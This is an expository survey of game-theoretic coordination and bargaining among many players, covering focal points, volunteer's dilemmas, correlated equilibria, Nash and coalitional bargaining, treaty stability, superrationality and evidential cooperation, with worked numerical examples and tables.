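Gilbert is right that focal points can't be derived from rationality alone. But the objection has limited force in practice, because a rational player who knows from experience that people tend to choose the option that stands out has an ordinary reason to choose it too. Even a slight tendency can be enough, as the level-k example shows.

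### How players describe their options

In "Variable Universe Games" (1993), Bacharach made players' descriptions of their options part of the theory. He proposed that players can choose only among acts they can describe, and that what they can describe depends on their frame, or way of seeing the situation. For example, someone who has not noticed a difference between two objects cannot decide to take one rather than the other.

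Suppose two players must pick the same disc out of ten. Two discs are red and eight are blue, and one of the blue discs has a faint scratch. Everyone notices colour, but each player notices the scratch only with probability v. If both players pick a red disc at random, they match half the time, compared with one time in eight if both pick a blue one. If everyone who notices the scratch picks that disc, a player who notices it matches whenever the other player does too, which happens with probability v. The scratched disc is therefore a better choice than a red one only if v is greater than one half.

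So a good focal point has to be both distinctive and easy to notice, and these qualities often conflict. Close attention can even make coordination harder. If everyone sees a scratch on one disc, a bubble in another and a stain on a third, but has no way to rank these flaws, picking a flawed disc succeeds only one time in three, and red is the better choice again.

With five players, the rule for choosing between the scratch and the colour stays the same, because both chances are raised to the fourth power, but the chance of everyone matching falls sharply. If 90 per cent of people notice the scratch, a player who sees it can expect all four others to pick that disc 66 per cent of the time. Players who choose by colour all pick the same red disc only one time in 16.

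### When players must choose differently

Some problems require players to do different things, so a rule that sends everyone to the same option is useless. Lewis's example is a telephone call that gets cut off. If both people ring back, both find the line engaged, and if both wait, the call doesn't resume. A convention that the original caller rings back works because it gives the two people different roles.

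The sociologist Andreas Diekmann studied a version with many players in "Volunteer's Dilemma" (1985). Each of N players receives a benefit b if at least one of them volunteers, and each volunteer bears a cost c, which is less than b. Witnesses to an accident may be in this position when one call for an ambulance is enough. Despite its name, the game is not an N-player dilemma as defined earlier, because a player who is sure that nobody else will volunteer does better by volunteering. There are N equilibria in which exactly one player volunteers, and each player would prefer the volunteer to be someone else.

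If nothing distinguishes the players, they may all follow the same rule. Let q be the probability that each player does not volunteer. Volunteering pays b − c for certain. Holding back pays b unless all N − 1 others hold back too, so on average it pays b(1 − q^(N−1)). Players are willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires

q^(N−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

Nobody volunteers with probability q^N, which is

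(c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Players | Chance that each volunteers | Average number of volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.80 | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 0.74 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.70 | about 50% |

Help becomes less likely as the number of potential helpers grows. Each player must face the same chance, c/b, that all the others hold back, so when there are more others, each of them must be less likely to act. The risk that nobody helps rises towards c/b but never exceeds it. Each player's average payoff is 0.5 at every group size, whereas ten players would average 0.95 if exactly one of them always volunteered.

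This equilibrium gives an odd result when the players' costs differ. Suppose that volunteering costs one of two players 0.4 and the other 0.6. Each must volunteer with the probability that makes the other indifferent between volunteering and not, so the player with the lower cost volunteers 40 per cent of the time and the one with the higher cost 60 per cent. Diekmann noted this in later work on unequal costs. Common sense suggests that the player with the lower cost should volunteer, and that is also an equilibrium. The difference in cost can serve as a focal point if both players know about it.

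Needing several volunteers can make matters worse. In the earlier threshold game, where contributing costs 1 and everyone receives 2 if at least five of the ten players contribute, contributing is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50 per cent chance that exactly four of the other nine contribute. If those nine all contribute with the same probability, that chance is at most 26 per cent. The only equilibrium in which all ten follow the same rule is therefore one where nobody contributes. To do better, the players need some way to distinguish among themselves so that they can follow different rules.

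### Coordinating by a signal

A public signal can do this. Suppose all ten players in the volunteer's dilemma see a screen that shows the name of one of them, chosen at random. If the named player expects nobody else to act, they get 0.5 by volunteering and nothing by refusing. Each of the others gets 1 by holding back and 0.5 by volunteering. Everyone therefore has a reason to follow the screen, so somebody always volunteers and each player averages 0.95. In the threshold game, the screen could show the names of the five contributors, who would then have no reason to quit. Over many rounds, the ten players would average 2.5 each.

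The mathematician Robert Aumann gave the general definition of correlated equilibrium in 1974. A device draws a combination of actions from a distribution that the players know, and gives each player only their own instruction. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey, as at a traffic light.

Private recommendations can give players higher average payoffs than public ones. In a two-player example of Aumann's, each player can yield or push. If both yield, each gets 6. If one pushes and the other yields, the pusher gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both push, neither gets anything. A public coin toss to decide who pushes gives them 4.5 each on average, and independent randomising gives 4.67. Suppose instead that a mediator chooses with equal probability among the three combinations in which at least one player yields, and tells each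 player only their own part. A player told to yield doesn't know whether the other will push. They get 4 on average by obeying and 3.5 by pushing, so they obey. A player told to push knows that the other will yield, so they obey too. Each player then gets 5 on average.

A signal has no such effect in the linear public goods game, where a player earns more by keeping the unit whatever the signal is. Universal defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium, just as it is the only Nash equilibrium. Signals settle who does what when players are willing to do their part, but they don't change the incentive to defect.

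Players must also agree on which signal to follow and how to read it. If two screens named different volunteers, the group would need a focal point or a convention to choose between them. Aumann showed in 1987 that players who start from the same beliefs, and whose rationality is common knowledge, will act as if in some correlated equilibrium. There may be many such equilibria, so players still need to agree on a signal.

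However, the method works well as the group grows. If the named player misses the screen one time in ten and the others follow its instructions, the group fails 10 per cent of the time whether it has two members or a hundred, because only one person has to act.

### Artificial agents without communication

Computer scientists met the same problem in distributed artificial intelligence, the study of programs that solve problems together. According to Rosenschein's *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*, earlier researchers assumed that a system's components shared a common interest, and he and his colleagues extended the field to self-interested agents. In *Cooperation Without Communication*, Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein (1986) asked what such agents can achieve without exchanging messages. They defined a basic standard of rationality, compared several assumptions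 about whether the agents' choices are independent, and showed the advantages of judging whole decision procedures as well as individual actions.

In the public goods example, whether an agent can reject contributing depends on whether it assumes its choice is independent of the others'. An agent that assumes nothing about how the choices are related can safely reject an option only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of the alternative. It therefore can't reject contributing, which can return as much as 3, while keeping the unit can return as little as 1. An agent that assumes its choice has no bearing on the others' can compare the two options for each number of other contributors. It rejects contributing because keeping the unit returns more in every case.

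The game with High and Low shows what an agent can gain from a standard for procedures. Neither button is always better than the other, so an agent that only rejects inferior actions has no reason to press High. But if all agents follow the procedure "if one combination is best for every agent, do your part in it", they get the higher payoff without communicating. This closely resembles team reasoning, although a designer can program the procedure into an agent instead of hoping that the agent will identify with a group. The procedure fails in the game with ten buttons, because ten combinations are equally good.

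The framework had circulated as a Stanford report in 1984. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) extended it in *Deals Among Rational Agents* by letting agents make promises. They found that some kinds of encounter allow mutual benefit only if the agents can communicate.

Rosenschein and Sarit Kraus later brought Schelling's focal points into the field in a 1992 paper, "The Role of Representation in Interaction". Like Bacharach's players, a program can single out only what its representation of the problem lets it describe. Programs from one designer can share a representation and a rule for ranking what stands out. Aharon and colleagues, including Kraus, warn that agents built on different language models may have different notions of salience and could then fail to coordinate, even if each is competent on its own.

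## Theory: bargaining among many parties

Players who can talk and make binding agreements can coordinate on an outcome without a focal point. But they usually rank the outcomes differently, so they have to bargain over which to choose. In the public goods example, all ten players gain if everyone contributes, yet each would prefer an agreement that exempts them. Bargaining theory predicts fairly precisely what two parties will agree on. With three or more, one refusal may block everybody, and some of the parties may prefer a separate deal among themselves.

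### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 Nash described a two-player bargaining problem by the set of payoffs the players could reach by agreeing and a disagreement point, which is what each gets if bargaining fails. As Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, explains, Nash then looked for a rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: no other possible agreement is better for one player without being worse for the other.
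- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both players get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of a player's payoffs does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements that the players would not have chosen become unavailable, they still choose the same one.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It selects the agreement with the largest product of gains,

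(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u is a player's payoff from the agreement and d is their payoff at the disagreement point.

For the proof, we can choose units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). If the players can also agree on lotteries, no agreement gives them more than 2 in total. In a larger problem where they could reach any pair of payoffs with a total of at most 2, symmetry and efficiency would require them to choose (1, 1). The original problem lacks only alternatives that they would not have chosen, so they choose (1, 1) there too.

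The same reasoning works for N parties if only the whole group can produce a gain, a case Serrano calls a pure bargaining problem. The parties then maximise the product of all N gains. Suppose three parties can divide 12 if they all agree, and would otherwise get 0, 0 and 3. Together they can gain 9, and the product is largest when each gains 3, so they get 3, 3 and 6. In the public goods example, where each player has 1 without an agreement, the solution is for all ten to contribute and get 3 each.

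Equal gains in money follow only when everyone values each unit of money equally. If two parties divide 12 and one has a payoff equal to the square root of the amount it receives, as a cautious person might, that party gets 4 and the other gets 8. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule in 1975 that drops the independence axiom and gives each party the same fraction of its highest possible payoff. Under their rule, the cautious party gets 4.58.

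The axioms don't describe how anyone bargains. If two players each name a demand, and receive what they asked for as long as the demands add up to no more than 12, any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 12 is a Nash equilibrium. Nash showed in 1953 that a little uncertainty about the total available leads the players close to his solution, because each weighs the gain from asking for slightly more against the risk of asking for too much.

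### Offers and counter-offers

Ariel Rubinstein modelled the process of bargaining in 1982. Two players take turns to propose a division. Each refusal delays agreement by a round, and each round of delay makes a payoff worth only δ times as much. Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

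Let s be the proposer's share. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer, which is worth δs now, so the proposer offers exactly δs and keeps the rest. Therefore s = 1 − δs, which gives

s = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ at 0.9, the proposer gets 6.32 of the 12 and the responder gets 5.68. Rubinstein proved that no other outcome is possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. As δ approaches 1, the advantage of proposing first disappears and the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution.

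A model of the bargaining process also shows what belongs in the disagreement point. In the three-party case, the third party's 3 might be what it receives if negotiations break down, or it might be an outside option, which it can get only by walking away. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued in 1989 that a threat to take an outside option is credible only if the option is better than the agreement. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, likewise treat such options as limits on the agreement instead of subtracting them from the payoffs. If all three disagreement payoffs are 0 and the 3 is only an outside option, the parties split the 12 equally, because the third party's share of 4 is more than its outside option. If that option were 5, the third party would get 5 and the others 3.5 each.

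### Why three players can agree on anything

Shaked showed that Rubinstein's result fails when three players take turns to propose and both of the others must accept. Suppose they are dividing 12, δ is 0.9, and everyone expects player 1 to get nothing and the others to get 6 each. Player 1 instead proposes to keep 2 and give the others 5 each. In Shaked's equilibrium, a greedy proposal like this leads everyone to expect that the whole 12 will go to one of the responders offered less than half, here player 2. Player 2 refuses the 5, because 12 in the next round is worth 10.8 now, and player 1 still gets nothing.

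The construction works for every division if δ is at least one half, as *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* (2021) explains. A proposer who tries to keep more than expected leaves less than 12 for the other two, so at least one of them gets an offer below 6. That player will hold out for the whole 12 if δ × 12 is at least 6. With n players, one of the n − 1 responders must get an offer of less than 1/(n − 1) of the total, so the same argument needs only

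δ ≥ 1/(n − 1).

For ten players the threshold is 0.11. For two it is 1, which no impatient player reaches, so Rubinstein's result survives there.

Theorists often restore a single prediction by considering only stationary strategies, in which players behave the same way whatever has happened before. With three players and δ at 0.9, the players then receive 4.43, 3.99 and 3.59 of the 12, in the order in which they propose. But this also restricts what players believe. If a player's stationary strategy is to offer an equal split, the others must still expect that offer next time, even if the player has always demanded 60 per cent.

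Krishna and Serrano (1996), in *Multilateral Bargaining*, changed the procedure instead. A responder who accepts an offer takes the agreed share and leaves, while those who refuse continue bargaining with the proposer over what remains. In the case above, player 3 can now accept the 5 whatever player 2 does. If player 2 refuses, only two players are left, with 7 to divide, and Rubinstein's result applies. Player 2 would then get at most 3.68, by proposing next, and that is worth 3.32 now, so player 2 should accept the 5 too. Nobody can punish a player for accepting, and the same reasoning extends to larger groups one player at a time. With three players, the proposer gets 4.29 and the others 3.86 each. These shares also approach the Nash solution as δ approaches 1.

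*Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution* obtains a unique outcome in a similar way, using a chain of two-player sessions in which one player settles and leaves each time. But Baliga and Serrano (2001), in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, found that several outcomes become possible again if responders learn only their own shares. Maurya, in *A Comment on "Multilateral Bargaining"*, argues that Krishna and Serrano's analysis does not apply when the surplus exists only after everyone has agreed. A developer assembling land from several owners is in this position, as is a group that has yet to create a public good.

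Changing who risks elimination after a refusal can also make expected payoffs predictable. In *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat*, a refusal may eliminate the proposer but never the responders. Many equilibria remain, including some in which players never agree, but each player's expected payoff is the same in all of them. Proposing becomes a disadvantage. If a refused proposer survives with probability 0.9, the first proposer expects 3.80 of the 12, the next 3.99 and the last 4.22.

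### Coalitions and the core

So far, no subgroup could gain anything by itself. When some subgroups, or coalitions, can do so, an agreement has to satisfy those coalitions as well as each individual. The core is the set of agreements that no coalition can improve on for all its members by acting alone.

The core may be empty. Suppose any two of three players can form a majority and take the whole 12. If two of them plan to take 6 each, the third can offer one of them 7 and keep 5. The player now left out can then make a better offer to one of that pair, and so on. Every division is open to such an offer, because ruling them all out would require each pair's shares to total at least 12, and therefore all three shares to total at least 18. The core would be non-empty if each pair could secure no more than 8.

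A less symmetrical case shows how the main solutions differ. Suppose A, B and C can divide 12 together, A and B can secure 10 without C, and no other pair or individual can secure anything. The core then contains every division of the 12 that gives A and B at least 10 between them and gives nobody a negative share.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product of gains, ignoring A and B's alternative | 4 | 4 | 4 |
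| Largest product of gains within the core | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Vohra and Ray's full theory | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Shapley value | 5.67 | 5.67 | 0.67 |

Vohra and Ray derive a version of Nash's solution in which a coalition's alternative restricts the agreement but does not otherwise affect it. If A and B could secure only 7, it would make no difference, because an equal split already gives them 8. In their full theory, a coalition that breaks away must apply the same bargaining rule to itself, so A and B would split their 10 equally. Giving A 5 is then enough to prevent the split, since A has nothing to gain by leaving. (Giving B 5 and A 3.5 works equally well.)

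This division is outside the core, because A and B could leave and take 5.5 and 4.5. Vohra and Ray exclude that deal by assuming that every coalition follows the same rule. The assumption also lets them predict an outcome under majority rule, where the core is empty. Two players take 6 each, and neither would gain by leaving to share equally with the third. Because it relies on this assumption, their theory is less convincing for groups whose members would readily make an unequal deal to break up an agreement.

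Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. It gives each player the average amount they add to what the group can secure when players join one at a time, taken over every possible order. C adds 2 when joining last, which happens in a third of the orders, and otherwise adds nothing, so C's value is 0.67. The rule always gives an answer, but that answer may not be stable. Under majority rule, it gives each player 4, although any two of them could take 6 each.

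### Majority bargaining

David Baron and John Ferejohn modeled majority rule differently in "Bargaining in Legislatures" (1989). In each round, one of N players, chosen at random, proposes a division. If a majority accepts, the game ends, so the excluded players have no chance to make a better offer. Otherwise, a new round begins.

With stationary strategies and identical players, each expects 1/N of the total if the game continues. A vote therefore costs δ/N. If N is odd, the proposer needs (N − 1)/2 votes besides their own, offers nothing to anyone else, and keeps

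1 − δ(N − 1)/(2N).

When players are very patient, the proposer's share is two thirds with three players and three fifths with five, and it falls towards one half as the group grows. With 12 to divide among three players, the proposer takes 8, one other player gets 4 and the third gets nothing. A proposer who needed unanimous agreement would keep only about a third, because both other players would have to get as much as they expected from continuing to bargain. Baron and Ferejohn also showed that without the restriction to stationary strategies, any division can be an equilibrium outcome among five or more patient players, so majority rule doesn't remove the problem that Shaked found.

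Majority rule can also make a strong fallback position a disadvantage. In Nash's solution, a player with a better disagreement payoff always gets more. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) analysed bargaining that may break down after a failed round and found the same under unanimity. Under any less demanding rule, they found that a better disagreement payoff can reduce what a player expects to receive. That player has to be offered more to vote yes, and a proposer who doesn't need every vote can turn to players who will accept less.

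### Agreements that outsiders benefit from

In an N-player dilemma, a player who refuses to join an agreement still benefits from it, so whether the agreement is stable depends on what the others would do if someone left. In the public goods example, a player who withdraws from full contribution gains if the other nine keep contributing, but not if they stop.

The definition of the core doesn't specify how the remaining players respond when a coalition leaves. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies compromises among agents who cannot communicate, in a model where the benefits from different players' actions are added together. If a coalition that leaves expects the remaining players to choose, from the responses that are efficient for them, the one that is worst for the coalition, the core always contains at least one agreement. If the remaining players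 revert to a Nash equilibrium instead, the core can be empty, because cooperation between some players may harm others.

In "Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements" (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied treaties between states that no outside authority can force to join or stay. Such a treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given how the members would adjust. Suppose that members in the public goods example contribute only when doing so leaves them better off as a group than if everyone defected. The treaty then needs at least four members, since four is the smallest profitable coalition.

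With four members, each gets 1.2. If one leaves, the other three stop contributing and everyone gets 1, so nobody leaves. Each outsider gets 2.2, and joining would reduce this to 1.5, so nobody joins. In a coalition of five, any member can leave and get 2.2 instead of 1.5, because the remaining four still gain by contributing and would hurt themselves by carrying out a threat to stop. Only an agreement with exactly four members is stable, and it achieves 40 per cent of the possible gain.

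The size of the stable agreement depends on the marginal return, m.

| m, with ten players | Payoff if all contribute | Members | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 7 | 1.05 | 2.05 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 30% |

When contributions are more valuable, a smaller group can profit from contributing alone, so fewer members are essential to the agreement. Barrett similarly concluded that treaties attract many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than the countries would achieve separately. In the table, agreements with more valuable contributions still produce a larger total gain, but they leave a much larger part of the possible gain unrealized.

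Even when parties can enforce their agreements, full cooperation can fail because any of them can refuse to sign. In an example from Vohra and Ray, three identical countries reduce pollution at rising cost, and any coalition can make binding agreements and payments among its members. Each country gets 2.67 when they all act separately and 3.46 when all three cooperate. If one leaves, the other two still do better by cooperating and get 2.89 each, while the country that left gets 3.50. An agreement that keeps all three would therefore have to give each at least 3.50, but full cooperation produces only 3.46 per country.

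Players who look further ahead may sustain larger agreements. Suppose that one member leaves a coalition of eight in the public goods example. Each of the remaining seven gets 2.1, but would get 2.2 as an outsider once only four members were left. More members therefore leave until the coalition reaches four. A member of the coalition of eight who foresees this will stay, because staying gives 2.4 and leaving gives only 2.2. A coalition of ten still fails, because a player who leaves can expect the coalition to settle at eight members, which would give that player 3.4 instead of 3. Vohra and Ray's theory uses the same kind of foresight. In their example of a cartel of three identical firms, one firm's departure would lead the other two to split up as well, so no firm gains by leaving.

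### Making larger agreements hold

One remedy is a minimum-participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only if enough parties sign. Suppose the clause in the public goods example requires all ten players to sign. Once the other nine have signed, the last player gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. Signing is also safe, because nobody has to contribute unless all ten sign. The clause turns the dilemma into a game in which players need only be sure that the others will sign.

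The clause has two weaknesses. If nine players sign and the tenth refuses, the nine would get 2.7 each by going ahead, so the holdout may expect them to abandon the clause. Requiring unanimity also means that one mistake can stop the agreement, and this risk grows with the size of the group, as it does for the trigger strategy. A clause that requires seven signatures is less vulnerable to one holdout, but it again leaves open which three players will stay out.

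A group can instead make staying outside less attractive. A player gains 0.7 by leaving a large coalition, so a penalty above 0.7, or a members-only benefit of the same size, removes the incentive to leave. Imposing the penalty must also be worthwhile for those who do it.

Members can also pay outsiders to contribute. If four players are committed to contributing, they can offer the other six slightly more than 0.7 each, which costs each member about 1.05. All ten then contribute, leaving the four with about 1.95 each, up from 1.2, and the other six with about 3.7 each. Every player gains, but each of the four would rather have been one of the six. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco found in 1993 that members' payments could enlarge environmental agreements only if some countries were committed to cooperating.

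### Threats and the disagreement point

Because a player's share depends on what happens without an agreement, players may try to make disagreement worse for others. In the earlier example, three parties would get 0, 0 and 3 without an agreement and 3, 3 and 6 with one. Suppose the first party can commit to making the second lose 6 if bargaining fails, though it would then lose 1 itself. The disagreement point becomes −1, −6 and 3. Each party now gains 5.33 from agreement, and their payoffs become 4.33, −0.67 and 8.33.

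In 1953 Nash extended his bargaining theory to let players choose threats before bargaining, and Treutlein shows that the resulting agreement can leave a player worse off than a Nash equilibrium would. In the three-party example, the first party gains 1.33 from a threat it never carries out, the third gains 2.33 by doing nothing, and the second ends up worse off than if nobody had bargained. With N parties, the threatening party recovers only 1/N of the total loss it threatens, so in a group of ten the same threat would lower its payoff by 0.3. Under this rule, threats against one player are therefore less profitable in larger groups, although a threat that hurts everyone may not be.

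In the linear public goods game, keeping the unit is both the best choice for the player and the most harmful to the others, so players have no reason to adopt a different fallback as a threat.

A possible remedy is to accept only disagreement points that the players would have an incentive to carry out. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor proposes that players who fail to agree should fall back on a correlated equilibrium. The first party's threat would then have no effect, because carrying it out after bargaining had failed would only lower its own payoff by 1. The proposal gives up the principle that having more options can never hurt a player. In Diffractor's example, two drivers are heading towards each other, and one whose car has no steering wheel can expect the other to swerve. Having a steering wheel could leave that driver worse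 off, because he might then have to swerve himself.

Many games have several correlated equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. To extend the proposal to N players, Diffractor would divide the gains by the Shapley value. But this requires knowing what each coalition could secure alone, which depends on whether the players outside it act as one bloc, form several blocs or act separately.

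## Theory: cooperation among agents that reason alike or read each other's code

Repeated play and binding agreements make cooperation worthwhile by changing what happens to a player who defects. Theories of both usually assume that a player's choice carries no information about what the others are choosing at the same time. This assumption fails when ten copies of one program play the public goods example once, with identical inputs and no randomness, because they all make the same choice. Either all contribute and get 3 each, or all keep their unit and get 1 each. Decision theorists disagree about whether this gives a copy a reason to contribute.

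### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) argues that rational people are in much the same position as the copies, an idea he introduced in a 1983 *Scientific American* column. If a problem has a correct answer, everyone who reasons well will find it, just as two schoolchildren in different states will both get 39 when dividing 507 by 13. Rational players in a symmetric dilemma will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and each prefers that all cooperate. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they are rational, assume the others are rational, and assume the others make this assumption too.

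He tried the argument on twenty friends. Each chose once, by telephone and without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen. If everyone had cooperated, each would have received $57, and if everyone had defected, each would have received $19. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. Cooperators would have received more than $19 only if at least eight people had cooperated.

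The cooperators Hofstadter quotes had other reasons for their choice. One flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Scott Buresh, who defected, came closest to the argument. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed the others felt the same, and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. He then defected, because defecting pays more however many others cooperate. He had used his own mind to predict the others but treated his final decision as independent of theirs. The argument requires clever people who face the same problem to reach the same conclusion, and the answers of Hofstadter's twenty friends, though a small and unusual sample, show that they need not.

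Thinking alike can also undermine cooperation. Hofstadter's friend Robert Wolf imagined twenty people who can each push a button for a certain $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining is worthwhile only if each of the other nineteen is at least 89 per cent likely to refrain. A player who has a slight doubt, and assumes that the others share it, now has reason to doubt more, and the others presumably do too. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and suspects that quick thinkers are more prone to it than slow ones.

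### The Platonia dilemma

Superrational players sometimes need to do different things. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, twenty people who cannot contact one another may each apply for a billion dollars. An applicant gets the money only if no one else applies. If they all apply or all stay out, no one wins, so each should decide at random whether to apply.

If each of N players applies with probability p, the chance of exactly one application is

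N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1),

which is highest at p = 1/N. Twenty players should therefore each apply with probability 1/20. They then produce a winner 38 per cent of the time, so each has a 1.9 per cent chance of the prize. In very large groups, the chance of a winner falls only slightly, to 37 per cent.

The same method gives a best common rule for the games in earlier sections. The table compares it with the Nash equilibrium in which everyone follows the same rule.

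| Game | Common rule in Nash equilibrium | Average payoff | Best common rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, ten players | Never contribute | 1 | Always contribute | 3 |
| Threshold of five, ten players | Never contribute | 1 | Contribute 73% of the time | 2.21 |
| Volunteer's dilemma, ten players | Volunteer 7% of the time | 0.5 | Volunteer 28% of the time | 0.82 |
| Platonia dilemma, twenty players | Always apply | 0 | Apply 5% of the time | 1.9% of the prize |

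None of the best common rules is a Nash equilibrium. In the Platonia dilemma, a player who expects the other nineteen to follow the rule could raise their chance of winning from 1.9 to 38 per cent by always applying. The temptation to apply anyway is strongest after an unlucky roll, when a player who obeys the rule is sure to get nothing. Hofstadter answers that a player who gives in never really decided to abide by the die, and that a superrational player would have no trouble refraining. For players with less willpower, he imagines a button that rolls the die and immediately acts on the result.

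### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers have two main theories of how an agent should account for the connection between its own choice and other people's choices. In causal decision theory, an agent compares what each action would bring about. In evidential decision theory, an agent compares the results it would expect on learning that it had taken each action. The theories differ when an action is evidence of something that it does not cause.

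The difference can be worked out for the public goods game. Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will contribute with probability a if the player contributes, and with probability b if the player keeps the unit. The expected payoffs are then

m + m(N − 1)a from contributing, and

1 + m(N − 1)b from keeping.

Let D be a − b, the amount by which contributing raises the probability that each other player contributes. Evidential reasoning favours contributing when

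D ≥ (1 − m) / (m(N − 1)).

In the ten-player example this is 0.7/2.7, or 0.26. The same ratio gave the patience needed for the trigger strategy, because in both cases a defector loses a share of the others' contributions. A player who always defects against the trigger strategy loses them in every round after the first, and those rounds carry a share δ of the total weight. In the single game, a defector expects to lose a share D of them immediately.

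Only some of the other players need to be like the player, because only the average of D across all the others matters. Suppose that some of the other nine are certain to choose as the player does, and the rest choose independently. With two such copies the average is 0.22, which is too low. With three it is 0.33, which is enough. The three copies and the player make four, the size of the smallest profitable coalition.

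A causal decision theorist would keep the unit even among nine exact copies of themselves. One of Hofstadter's friends, Sidney Nagel, argued that his choice would not affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed, and then defecting paid more. Hofstadter replies by imagining sealed envelopes that contain other people's answers to a division problem. Someone who corrects a mistake in their own answer will revise their opinion of what the envelopes contain, although the contents haven't changed. In the same way, a player who finds a convincing argument for cooperating should expect that the others have found it too.

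This shows that superrationality does not depend on influencing anyone at a distance. But it doesn't refute the causal theorist, who can accept the whole story and still reply that keeping the unit pays 0.7 more whatever the envelopes contain. The disagreement is about whether a player should compare actions while holding the others' choices fixed. Treutlein notes that some versions of causal decision theory also favour cooperating with a copy, as does functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere that procedure runs.

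Treutlein also suggests a possible wager for players who are unsure which theory is right. If a player weights each theory's assessment by the probability that the theory is correct, contributing is worthwhile in the example when the probability that evidential decision theory is correct, multiplied by D, is at least 0.26. In a group of a hundred with m fixed at 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.024, so even a small chance that evidential decision theory is correct could be enough to make contributing worthwhile. The wager assumes that gains under one theory can offset losses under the other, which a committed causal theorist has no reason to accept.

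### Cooperation with no contact at all

In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld extended Hofstadter's idea to agents too far apart ever to affect one another, a proposal now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many civilisations whose members reason much as people do but have different values. Some of them may care about what happens even in places they cannot reach. Each such civilisation could gain if the others spent some of their resources on its aims. They cannot trade or check what the others are doing, but each might take its own willingness to compromise as evidence that similar agents elsewhere are compromising too.

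Treutlein turned the proposal into a bargaining problem with incomplete information. Each of n players has a type, which describes its values and what it can do for each set of values. Players know their own type but have only probabilities for the others'. If benefits from different players add up, and all players of a type act alike, the expected payoff of a player of type t is

(what it does for itself) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × (what a player of type t′ does for type t),

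where p(t′ | t) is the probability it gives to any other player having type t′, and the sum runs over all types, including its own. When n is large, the first term hardly matters. The main cost of a compromise is then that other agents with the same values will spend less on them.

In one of Treutlein's examples, whether compromising is the better choice depends on the number of players. Each player is one of two equally likely types. It can compromise, which benefits every player, including itself, by 2, or act selfishly, which benefits only players of its own type by 3. Suppose each player is certain that the others will make the same kind of choice. With two players, each expects 4 from compromising and 4.5 from acting selfishly. With ten players, each expects 20 from compromising and 16.5 from acting selfishly.

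The agents must also settle on the same compromise without discussing it. Treutlein shows that an efficient outcome requires all of them to maximise the same weighted sum of their values, but many sets of weights are possible. Oesterheld had suggested putting everyone's values on a common scale and adding them up. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if they had never cooperated. He proposes the Nash bargaining solution as a possible focal point, because distant agents might all find its simple axioms persuasive. Each agent would use the solution only to guess what the others will choose, since no bargaining takes place.

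Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of dependency equilibrium to describe beliefs that could support such a compromise. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which each action that a player might take has the highest expected payoff, given what taking it would indicate about the others. (The definition gives actions with zero probability a small probability and lets it shrink towards zero.) In the public goods example, suppose everyone believes that the ten players will almost certainly all contribute, and that otherwise they will all keep their units. A player can then expect 3 from contributing and 1 from keeping, so full contribution is a dependency equilibrium. If the players' choices are independent, only Nash equilibria qualify.

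Dependency equilibrium rules out very few outcomes. Treutlein generalises Spohn's result that any outcome at least as good for everyone as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Such an outcome is supported by each player's belief that if they depart from it, the others will turn out to have played the Nash equilibrium. In the ten-player game, all 848 outcomes in which at least four players contribute and the rest free ride qualify. As in repeated play, the theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not which form it will take.

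Uncertainty about which other agents exist can make the gains from cooperation very small. Treutlein works through cases with two types of agent, each of which thinks its own type is at least as common as the other. The gains depend on how quickly extra resources lose their value.

| Probability that another agent has the other type | Gain if payoffs are square roots of resources | Gain if payoffs are logarithms of resources (a billion units each) |
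|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

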